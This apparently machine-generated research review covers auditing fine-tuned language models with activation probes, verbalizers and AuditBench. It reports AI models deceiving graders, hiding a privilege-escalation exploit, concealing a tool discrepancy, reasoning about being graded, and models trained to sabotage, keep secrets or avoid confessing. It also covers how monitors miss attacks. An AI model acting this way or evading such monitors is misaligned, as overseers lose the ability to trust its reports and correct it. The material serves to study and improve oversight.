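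The other three AgentDojo monitors failed differently. Gao set their thresholds using 100 harmless cases, more than enough to target a 10% false alarm rate, but the monitors still raised false alarms in 18.7% to 20.0% of harmless test cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a rate of 18.7% or higher would have had a probability of about 0.2%. So the test tasks probably differed from the calibration tasks in some way that affected the scores.

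Results also differed by type of task, which the pooled rates don't show. At the 5% setting, every correct detection and both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace. The text monitor's false-alarm rate was 14.3% on those tasks, compared with 2.7% overall.

Using ten attempts per case also affected the results. When Gao recalculated them with only the first attempt at each case, the text monitor caught 35.7% of positive cases at the 5% setting, compared with 5.3% with all ten. This comparison came after the main test and included only 14 positive cases, but it shows that a threshold for single attempts may be useless for a system that retries.

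The activation probe had an AUROC of 0.874 on the web-agent test, but calibration used only 23 independent harmless tasks, too few for either budget. Gao therefore set no threshold and did not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success. The test data had the same weakness, with 2,237 scored actions but only 28 independent harmless tasks.

Activations helped in the first two tests. At the 5% setting, adding them to the text monitor raised detection of high-stakes requests by 26.5 percentage points (95% interval 15.3 to 42.7) and of refusals by 10.6 points (7.5 to 13.9). Some of the refusal test requests also appeared in the training data, but the gain was still 8.3 points on the 762 that did not. The text monitor for high-stakes requests was a weak baseline, however, because it used only word statistics. In McKenzie and colleagues' comparison, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes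 cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

No monitor reached Gao's 80% target at both the 5% and 10% settings. One exploratory change suggests that part of the problem is what researchers optimise. When Gao trained the refusal probe specifically for low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% setting rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% setting lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

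The agent results are too narrow to show that activation monitors fail in general. They come from one layer of one 7B model, and AgentDojo supplied 38 positive cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set beforehand. The tests also used unmodified models rather than fine-tuned models under audit.

### Combining the scores of a run

Raising an alarm when any step's score exceeds the threshold is equivalent to applying the threshold to the run's maximum score. During a run, the monitor can keep a cumulative maximum, the highest score so far. Other ways of combining scores suit different kinds of misbehaviour. The table compares four methods on three invented ten-step runs.

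| Run | Scores | Mean | Maximum | Highest average of two neighbouring steps | Average of last two steps minus first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief attack | 0.9 and 0.8 at steps 4 and 5, otherwise 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Harmless, with one false spike | 0.9 at step 5, otherwise 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Gradual escalation | Rises evenly from 0 to 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

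The mean is higher for the harmless run than for either harmful one. The maximum can't separate the brief attack from the false spike, but averaging neighbouring steps can. Only the trend in the last column detects the gradual escalation.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared pooling methods on a much larger scale, over tokens instead of steps. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only short prompts and synthetic conversations for most of the probes. They then tested the probes on prompts padded with large amounts of code. The harmless examples among these prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

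| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Weighted mean (attention) | 87.9% | 0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Sum of 20 maxima | 0% | 82.1% | 20.9% | 9.8% |
| Maximum of weighted 10-token averages | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |

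The mean missed almost every long attack because so much code diluted the short request. The sum of maxima raised too many false alarms on long prompts, which have more tokens that might score high, just as a long run has more steps that might trigger a false alarm. The last method, which the researchers selected for further experiments, uses learned weights and avoids both extremes on long prompts. It still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation begins innocently and becomes malicious over several turns. The harmless conversations in that test covered similar subjects.

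Each probe had a single threshold, chosen on short prompts, so the errors were also partly due to thresholds that didn't suit longer text. Training a weighted-mean probe on long prompts largely solved the problem. It missed 1.3% of long attacks with a 1.2% false-alarm rate, but training took 22 times the resources. These probes screened users' requests to an ordinary model, so the results don't show which method would best detect an agent's own misbehaviour.

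The best method also depends on what the probe detects. McKenzie and colleagues tried six methods for detecting high-stakes conversations. The mean and two kinds of weighted mean worked best, probably because the stakes depend on the whole conversation rather than one phrase. A probe on the last token did poorly.

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, also found that a single token was unreliable. They tried to predict whether a reasoning model's answer would be harmful from its activations during the long chain of thought it writes before answering. Probes that used only the last token had an average AUROC of 0.720, compared with 0.913 for mean pooling and 0.925 for maximum pooling. The single-token score changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so the result depended heavily on which token they used.

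The same study followed the probe's score through the reasoning. The researchers took the highest value so far of each number in the probe's internal representation and computed the score from these maxima, so the score could fall as well as rise. They then trained a second classifier on features of the resulting curve, such as its slope, its variability and how long it stayed high. This raised AUROC by an average of 21.7 points (on a scale of 100) where the original probe was weakest.

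Part of that gain may not come from trends. On one dataset, the original probe for Gemma 4 12B had an AUROC of 0.307, which means it mostly ranked cases backwards. The curve classifier raised the AUROC to 0.802, or to 0.933 when trained on examples from that dataset, but reversing the probe's scores would give 0.693 without using the curve. When the original probe worked well, as with Qwen3-4B at 0.875, a curve classifier trained on data from the same source as the probe's did slightly worse, at 0.863. These curves cover the reasoning for one reply, and trends over the steps of an agent's run may behave differently.

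### Do monitors get worse as transcripts lengthen?

Text monitors often miss more dangerous actions late in a long run. *Classifier Context Rot* reports that three frontier models missed dangerous actions by coding agents 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first.

The size of the decline varies between models. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven text monitors on agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. Two of them were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this. An auditor therefore has to test each monitor on sessions as long as those it will be used on.

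Length also affects some tasks more than others. When *AgentProcessBench* analyzed only the longest quarter of trajectories in each dataset, accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points for judging individual steps and by 10.8 to 21.7 points for finding the first error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) likewise found that locating the step where a run went wrong was harder in longer runs, while detecting that a run had failed did not depend on length in the same way. The models detected failures much better in command-line runs than in software-engineering runs (F1 of about 88% compared with 70%), although the two kinds of run were about equally long.

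Run length can cause errors in an activation monitor even if the language model represents the danger just as clearly at step 100 as at step 1. The results for Gemini show that pooling alone can make a probe miss almost everything or flag most harmless prompts. An auditor should therefore plot both the individual step scores and the rate of alarms per run against length. If the step scores for comparable events stay the same while the alarm rate changes, the pooling rule is probably the cause.

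### Thresholds after fine-tuning

Gao's AgentDojo thresholds failed even though the agent's weights had not changed. If an auditor sets a threshold on the reference model and applies it to the fine-tuned model, the threshold can fail in two more ways.

Fine-tuning can change a monitor's scores for individual steps. If it raised the false-alarm rate per step as much as in Shire and Kim's worst case, from about 1% to 15%, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent steps would rise from about 10% to about 80%.

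Detection at a low false-alarm rate can also fall when the ranking hardly changes. Across all the updates Duan tested, the high-stakes probes lost a median of 0.014 in AUROC but a median of 11.7 percentage points in detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. The detection figure is much less precise than the AUROC figure because each probe had at most about 150 negative test examples, so one or two of them determined the 1% threshold.

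Fine-tuning can also change how long the agent runs. In *3DCodeFactory*, the median run grew from 85 to 160 turns. If a monitor's false-alarm rate stayed at 0.1% per turn and turns were independent, the chance of a false alarm during a median-length run would still rise from about 8% to 15%. An auditor could mistake the extra alarms for a sign of a new disposition.

The auditor should set the threshold on a control model that was harmlessly fine-tuned for the same job, because recalibrating on the audited model's own runs could hide the disposition under investigation. For a 5% limit on false alarms, this would take at least 59 independent harmless tasks, with runs about as long as the audited model's.

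An audit of recorded runs can also tolerate more false alarms than a monitor that interrupts users. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that their probes could work as a first filter with false-alarm rates of 20% to 40%, if a monitor that uses more compute checks what they flag. Kramár and colleagues similarly used a probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

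An auditor who only wants to know whether fine-tuning changed the scores may not need a threshold. They could run both models on the same 20 independent tasks and count how often the fine-tuned model's run has the higher maximum score. If fine-tuning made no difference, that count would be 15 or more about 2% of the time. Longer runs tend to have higher maxima, so the auditor should also compare stretches of equal length and replay the same histories through both models.

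## Describing activations in words over long transcripts

An alarm at step 40 of a run shows an auditor where to look, but not what the model was representing there. An activation verbalizer is a language model that turns activations into sentences, so unlike a probe, it might mention something the auditor had not thought to test for. The two main kinds are activation oracles and natural language autoencoders.

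### Activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles in 2025. An oracle is a copy of the model under study with an adapter trained to answer questions about activations. To use one, an auditor takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a transcript and save its activations at one or more tokens.
2. Write a question for the oracle, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?", with a placeholder token for each saved activation.
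3. While the oracle processes this prompt, add the saved activations to its own activations at the placeholders, usually in an early layer and scaled to a similar size.
4. Read the oracle's answer.

The oracle receives only the activations and the question, not the transcript. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes the three parts of the standard training data: questions and answers about conversations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and exercises in predicting the tokens just before or after an activation. For the first part, researchers might instruct a model to talk about paradoxes in quantum mechanics, save activations from the conversation, and train the oracle to answer questions about what the assistant is doing. They know the correct answers because they wrote the instruction.

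### Natural language autoencoders

Researchers rarely know what an activation represents, so they can write questions with labelled answers for only a narrow range of cases. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that describes activations in words without needing labelled answers. Anthropic explains that nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate, so a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description. A description is considered good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

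A natural language autoencoder (NLA) therefore has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer (AV) receives an activation h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description z. The reconstructor (AR) reads only z and produces an activation ĥ:

z ~ AV(· | h)

ĥ = AR(z)

The training objective is to minimise the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with smaller errors more likely. For example, if h = (0.6, 0.8), a description that leads to ĥ = (0.5, 0.8) has an error of 0.01, while one that leads to ĥ = (0.8, 0.6) has an error of 0.08, so the first becomes more likely. At the same time, supervised training teaches the reconstructor to map each description to the original activation.

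The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − average ‖h − ĥ‖² / average ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.20 and the autoencoder's error is 0.06, the FVE is 0.7. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

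This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE went up. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then added a penalty for straying far from that starting point. To check for a hidden code between the two parts, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

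### Inventions and restated text

The descriptions still contain many false claims. When an Opus 4.6 autoencoder described activations from a text about Korean historical records, it named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text did not mention. This kind of error is typical, because claims about the general theme are more often right than claims about names or quotations. A claim that recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens is also more likely to be true. These findings cover only claims about the text's content, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check against the text. Auditors care most about claims about what the model believes or intends, and the text usually can't confirm those.

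A question can also mislead an oracle by suggesting what a plausible answer would look like. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked their oracle why a model had given its answer to a query about electronic locks, the oracle invented a story about how memorable a brand name was. Simple changes in wording moved their oracles' scores by about 10%. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answered "No" to any yes-or-no question. One oracle's accuracy on a sycophancy test was 50%, no better than guessing, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83.

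Asking an oracle the same question several times can help filter out some made-up answers. Bauer and colleagues tested oracles on models trained to keep a secret word. Single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers sampled ten answers and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. This method also can't catch an error that the oracle makes every time.

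Even a true description may be useless if it only restates the nearby text, which the auditor already has. An oracle can roughly reconstruct that text from the activations and base its answer on it, a problem called text inversion. For example, if an agent has just written a command to delete a log, a description that mentions hiding evidence may only be a reasonable guess based on that command.

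Training an autoencoder can also reward it for restating the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built one that received activations from twelve consecutive tokens. Its longest verbatim quotations from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for a standard autoencoder. They then trained a reconstructor on only the last twelve tokens of text, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full autoencoder, so copying the text would earn most of the reward.

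To make restating less useful, Bauer and colleagues changed the questions they used to train oracles. They split a model's written reasoning in two, took activations from the first part and asked about the second. Another language model wrote the questions so that they could not be answered from the first part's text alone. This raised the oracles' score from 0.244 to 0.310 on a new set of tests where chance is 0. Further changes raised it to 0.435.

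### Readings from real audits

Anthropic has used autoencoders to audit its own models before release. One of the clearest successes involved early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoders' descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the reply began, and in one case before the prompt contained any plausible hint of it. They suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and later found such examples in the fine-tuning data.

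In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem by running code, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool ran, and a separate analysis of its SAE features supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

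Two cases involving Claude Mythos Preview are more worrying. In one training transcript, the model used a macro after being told not to, then added a variable indicating that it had used none. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions of its activations presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader. Bazzani and Mossing summarise another case, in which an early version of the model devised a privilege-escalation exploit and then removed evidence of it. The descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection and parts of the exploit as designed to look innocuous.

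The second case nearly meets the three conditions in the first section, because it involves a model still in training, a task with several actions and an internal measurement. But the model's actions showed it removing evidence, so a verbalizer that had only recovered the text might well have described this as concealment. A single case chosen because it was interesting also can't show how often such descriptions are wrong.

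Text inversion is less likely to explain what Anthropic found in Claude Opus 4.8. Bazzani and Mossing report that autoencoders turned up cases during training where the model seemed to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. According to the newsletter AI Central, this kind of unspoken reasoning occurred in about 5% of training episodes. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 describes the model's tendency to reason about grading as a trend worth watching, with apparently modest effects on behaviour.

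A verbalizer might still have mentioned a grader because the task looked like a test. Researchers can edit such a description to test whether it reflects something the model uses. In one experiment, a system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two resulting activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and steering in a random direction had less effect.

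### Does the model think it is being tested?

Verbalizers are well suited to detecting evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model may behave better when it expects to be graded, and it may not mention that expectation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a verbalizer to describe the activations at 50 random tokens from each Opus 4.6 transcript, and counted the model as aware if any description referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned it. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations.

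Nobody knows what the model believed in these tests, so the researchers could only check whether the measure moved in the expected direction, which it did. It generally fell when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answers when it thinks it is being evaluated, which gave them a label for each prompt. They first fine-tuned it on about 164,000 invented documents about "X100" models that use the symbol this way. They then trained it to stop discussing evaluation or the symbol in its reasoning while still putting § in its answers.

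The model's use of § depends heavily on whether it has been told that it is being tested. On harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, it used § in 5.0% of answers when the system prompt identified it as an X100 model. The rate rose to 94.3% when the model was also told that this was an evaluation, and fell to zero when it was told that this was not an evaluation. Without either statement, the model used § mainly in response to the format of exam questions, including in 99.7% of its answers to a multiple-choice test.

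The researchers then gave activations from this organism to an oracle trained on the original Qwen model, which had no information about the symbol's meaning. They asked, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The best version of the question, asked about an activation just before the model began to reason, predicted the symbol with a median AUROC of 0.632 across four benchmarks. With the oracle's adapter switched off, the same version scored 0.362 and the best of 18 versions scored 0.580, so training the oracle added little. Reversing the predictions that scored 0.362 would give 0.638, slightly better than the oracle, although an auditor without labels wouldn't know to reverse them.

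Even 0.632 may be too high, because the researchers chose the best version of the question using the same four benchmarks, and one of these had an obvious shortcut. Its prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Other methods were not much better. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661, and the best version of the Jacobian Lens, which converts activations into scores for words, had a median of 0.717.

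The label may cause some of the difficulty, because a model can recognise an exam format without representing anything like "I am in evaluation". The organism also almost never used § in agent tasks. On one set of these, telling it that it was being evaluated raised the rate only from 0.2% to 0.4%. The experiment combines a fine-tuned model with an internal measurement, but it therefore can't show whether an oracle would detect evaluation awareness during an agent's run. It also did not test autoencoders.

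### Tests with known answers

Bazzani and Mossing built three tests that resemble an auditor's work more closely. They trained autoencoders on layer 24 activations from Qwen3-8B, an ordinary chat model.

The first test measured latent knowledge, meaning information that a model has but can't or won't report when asked. Qwen was given blog posts, book extracts and English essays, and asked for the blogger's age group, the book's historical period or the essay writer's native language. Texts that gave the answer away were removed. Qwen then answered the same questions from descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random points in each text. With almost all 32 wordings, it was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

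These descriptions therefore gave Qwen more than it could already get from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when it read only the text. The text contained evidence that Qwen did not use, so an auditor with a stronger model might not have needed the activations.

The second test was about why a model made a mistake. Qwen saw 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square marked the right answer in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. If Qwen chose the marked option in the last question, the researchers asked that question again without the square to find out whether Qwen would have got it wrong anyway. A judge model then read a description of the activation at the last square and estimated whether the square had influenced Qwen.

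This test requires predicting what Qwen would have done in a different situation, and even a perfect description of the present situation might not include that information. Scores improved only during the first 100 rounds of training, and none of the researchers' changes to the autoencoder helped. The researchers suggest that the activations may contain little information of this kind, which would fit a separate finding that several activation-based tools did not help predict the effects of editing a prompt.

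The third test used 62 invented clerical tasks that took several turns, such as finding a citation or checking the status of a record. The tasks were impossible because the tool Qwen needed was broken. The researchers kept the cases in which Qwen reliably made up the missing information without admitting it. They checked whether descriptions of the made-up passage suggested that Qwen represented it as untrue. Some did, with phrases such as "mock license records".

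The method raised a false alarm on about 1% of transcripts without a fabrication. This is most reassuring if those transcripts also included a broken tool, since otherwise a verbalizer could be responding to the failed tool call. A larger problem is that results varied a great deal between autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, so the researchers did not use this test to compare designs. An auditor who trains one autoencoder and finds no sign of fabrication can't rule out that an autoencoder trained with another seed would have detected it.

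### More layers, earlier text and fewer false claims

A standard autoencoder reads one layer at one token, so it can miss information that is strongest elsewhere. Bazzani and Mossing tested theirs on six models trained to keep a secret word. Although they had trained it only on layer 24, it revealed the word more often when they gave it an activation from an early layer. They then built a version that reads layers 8 to 35 together but reconstructs only layer 24. It did better than the standard autoencoder on these models and about as well or better on the other tests.

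They also added a summary of earlier positions, z(t), which is a weighted average of the preceding activations:

z(t) = Σₛ aₛ W h(s), for all positions s before t

Here W is a learned matrix. The weights aₛ add up to 1 and are larger for positions that seem relevant to the current token. This improved guesses about a book's historical period but made little difference on the other tests.

To reduce false claims, the researchers trained the autoencoders for 50 more rounds with an extra reward. A judge model compared each description with the text before the activation and with several possible continuations, rewarding accurate claims and penalising false ones. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The autoencoders became less sensitive to concepts inserted by steering, but their performance otherwise declined little.

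They kept this phase short because an autoencoder that received the extra reward throughout training learned to be vague. For a notice about a Korean language event that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the standard autoencoder wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The one given the extra reward throughout mentioned a "likely university setting", which is accurate but tells an auditor much less. The judge could check only claims about the text, so this training gives no direct reason to trust the autoencoder's claims about the model's intentions.

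All the scores rose during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the autoencoders kept getting better at reconstruction and at finding secret words, but got worse at identifying historical periods and at describing how Qwen had solved mathematics problems. An auditor therefore can't choose an autoencoder by its FVE alone.

### How many tokens to average

Describing every token of a long run takes a lot of compute. At up to 150 tokens per description, the limit Bazzani and Mossing used, a run of 100,000 tokens would produce up to 15 million tokens of description. Describing a random sample of tokens takes less compute but can miss brief signals. If awareness of a test shows up at 20 of 5,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 will miss all 20 about 82% of the time. Something like this seems to have happened in an evaluation that gave Opus 4.6 the opportunity to blackmail an engineer. Fraser-Taliente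 and colleagues detected evaluation awareness in fewer transcripts from 50 descriptions per transcript than from reading what the model had written.

Pooling covers the whole run by averaging activations over a window of w tokens and describing the average:

h̄(t) = (1/w) Σ h(t − i) / ‖h(t − i)‖, for i from 0 to w − 1

Dividing by the length ‖h‖ stops a few large activations from dominating. With a window of 64 tokens, the 100,000-token run needs 1,563 descriptions.

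The best window width depends on how long the signal lasts, and Bazzani and Mossing found opposite results in two tests. Descriptions revealed a secret word most often at the start of the model's reply, so every increase in width made the word harder to recover. In the clerical tasks, every token of the made-up passage was about equally likely to reveal the fabrication, so widening the window improved detection until the window was longer than the passage, after which detection declined.

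Suppose a signal has strength 1 wherever it is present, and unrelated content adds independent noise of size 1 at every token. Averaging over w tokens divides the noise by √w. It also divides a signal present at only one token by w, but a signal present at every token in the window keeps its full strength.

| Window width | Signal-to-noise ratio, one-token signal | Signal-to-noise ratio, 16-token signal |
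|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 2 |
| 256 | 0.06 | 1 |

Real activations at neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the benefit of averaging is probably smaller than this. An auditor looking for an unknown disposition won't know how long its signal lasts, so they should use at least two widths. The most efficient plan is probably to cover the whole run with wide windows and read single tokens where brief signals are likely, such as at the start of a reply or just before a tool call.

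An autoencoder trained only on single tokens may also describe averages poorly. Bazzani and Mossing trained another version on single tokens three-quarters of the time and on windows of 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens the rest of the time. With wide windows, this version was better at finding secret words and concepts inserted by steering. Oracles can take several activations without averaging them. When Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning, the oracle's answers scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last activation and 2.10 with the last fifty. Qwen itself scored lower than 2.10 when it answered the question from the full text.

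### Which model should the verbalizer learn from?

To audit a fine-tuned model, an auditor can train a verbalizer on either the reference model or the fine-tuned model. A verbalizer trained on the reference model may misread directions that fine-tuning has changed, as some of Duan's probes did. Training on the fine-tuned model exposes the verbalizer to that model's activations, so this might seem the better choice.

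Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each keep one of five words secret, such as "leaf" or "moon", while giving hints about it. They then trained oracles on the original model and on each fine-tuned copy, using the same questions and answers. When the copies were trained only on secret-word data, the oracle trained on the original model named the word in 94% of tests. Oracles trained on copies with a different secret named it in 71%, and those trained on a copy with the same secret named it in only 35%.

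Each oracle's blind spot was limited to the secret word of the model it was trained on. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the oracle trained on a "leaf" model tended to find "moon" and miss "leaf", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. A probe on the oracle's later activations could still identify the missing word, so the information had reached the oracle. Removing the oracle's adapter from layers 18 to 23 also made the word more likely to appear in its answers. The "leaf" oracle probably learned to ignore "leaf" because the word was present in all the activations from the "leaf" model, whatever the right answer was.

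The effect was smaller for models that also learned to refuse questions about their secret, partly because every oracle did worse on them. Five secret words in one small model provide little evidence about complex dispositions, but an auditor might be looking for exactly this kind of trait, which fine-tuning adds to every activation.

An autoencoder might have the same problem for a different reason. If fine-tuning shifts every activation by the same amount, the reconstructor can learn to add that shift regardless of the description, so mentioning it would not improve the reconstruction. In one experiment, however, an autoencoder made from a fine-tuned model did reveal what the model had learned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training,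 and to hide that it was doing so. The fine-tuned model had learned about the biases from documents describing an invented Oxford study. The autoencoder's training data included none of these documents, yet its descriptions mentioned reward-model biases and sometimes the study itself.

Autoencoders trained on a later layer described individual biases but not the idea that connected them. The verbalizer was a copy of the organism, so its weights already contained information about the invented study. A mention of the study might therefore have come from those weights rather than from the activation being described. Such a mention would still help an auditor find out what the model had learned, but it would be weak evidence of what the model was representing at that step.

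Verbalizers trained on the reference model have had mixed results. They found secret words in experiments by Bersia and Gaintseva and by Bazzani and Mossing, but the oracle Donnelly and colleagues used did little better than chance at detecting evaluation awareness. That could be because fine-tuning had changed the activations, or because oracles are bad at this in any model. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need a comparable label for the original Qwen model, which almost never uses the symbol.

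An auditor who has both models can avoid some of these problems by replaying one transcript through the fine-tuned model F and the reference model R, then describing both sets of activations with one verbalizer trained on R. Suppose that, at the step where an agent edits a test, 14 of 20 descriptions of F's activations mention hiding the change, compared with 3 of 20 for R. Both models read the same text, so the difference can't be explained by the verbalizer restating the transcript.

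The verbalizer's descriptions of F may still be wrong. An auditor using an autoencoder can compare how well it rebuilds each model's activations. If the FVE is 0.75 for R but 0.50 for F, the descriptions are missing much of what changed. If it is 0.75 for both, a quarter of the variation is still unexplained, and the effect of a narrow fine-tuning run could lie entirely within that quarter. The auditor should therefore test the verbalizer on a model organism with a similar trait before treating a lack of worrying descriptions as evidence that F is safe.

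## Whether internal access helps an auditor

Probes, crosscoders and verbalizers all start from a model's activations, which the model computes from its input text. One could therefore argue that an auditor can't learn anything from the activations that isn't already in the text.

Gao sets the argument out formally. Let O be everything the model has read and written so far, θ its weights and A its activations. The same weights and the same text always produce the same activations, apart from rounding errors, so

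A = f_θ(O)

Let Y be whatever the auditor wants to predict, such as whether the agent's next action will be harmful. Then

I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left-hand side measures how much learning A would reduce uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows O. It is zero because that person could work out A from O. Any alarm rule h(A) applied to activations is also a rule h(f_θ(O)) applied to text, so the best possible text monitor does at least as well as the best possible probe.

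This holds only if O includes everything that affected the activations. A probe can easily beat a monitor that reads only the agent's messages if the model has also read a system prompt, tool descriptions and several files. In that case, the monitor may just need more text.

### Why activations might still help

Activations contain the results of computation that a text monitor would have to repeat, so a small probe may detect something that a text classifier could learn only from far more examples. An ideal reader could repeat any computation, but real readers can't, which is why most people would learn a lot from an exam's answer key even though the questions determine the answers. Gao cautions that when a probe outperforms a particular text monitor, the result shows only that the probe is better than that monitor. It doesn't show that the model has a hidden intention, or that the probe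 needs less data or computing power, which researchers would have to measure separately.

For fine-tuned models, the more important reply is that the equation holds for one fixed set of weights, but the auditor doesn't know what those weights will make the model do. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is harmless and a 50% chance that it was trained to sabotage code whenever it is told that nobody will review it. Both versions would write the same transcript on an ordinary task, so reading it leaves the chance of sabotage at 50%. But if the sabotage training shifted the model's activations on all text, as narrow fine-tuning often does, the auditor could tell from the activations which version this is, and so gain one bit of information about Y that the transcript lacks.

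An auditor usually has the weights too, and the text and weights together determine the activations. But nobody can read a disposition from billions of numbers, so recording activations and sampling more text are both practical ways to get information out of the weights. If the auditor thinks to mention that nobody will review the code, the model's reply may reveal the sabotage without access to activations. Experiments therefore need to show whether an auditor learns more from activations than from putting the same effort into more questions.

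### Comparing tools on AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them, to make comparisons of this kind. Half the models learned their behaviour from 6,000 multi-turn conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated it. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations that had revealed the behaviour.

They also used two methods to stop the models from confessing. They collected conversations in which a model playing the same role admitted its behaviour, and had another model rewrite the admissions. The simpler method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trained the models to imitate the rewritten conversations. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and produced models that confessed less often. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each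 combination of training methods.

The investigator agent was based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In all 13 configurations it could set a system prompt, send messages and continue a conversation, and in 12 of them it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if a judge model decided that at least one was right. In each configuration, the researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 runs.

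Some of the tools needed no access to activations. With prefilling, the investigator wrote the first words of the model's reply. With user sampling, the model wrote the user's next message, and with text completion it continued text that wasn't formatted as a chat. Each of these three tools also had a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and the investigator received all the results. Another tool supplied summaries of 50 conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program.

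The five white-box tools, which need activations, were the logit lens, SAE features, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. One steering vector pushed the model towards honesty, and the other pushed it towards the state it was in when a prefill prompted it to confess.

| Added tool | Success across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
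| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The effect of the white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the models.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
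| Conversations | SFT | Roughly flat, at about 34% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
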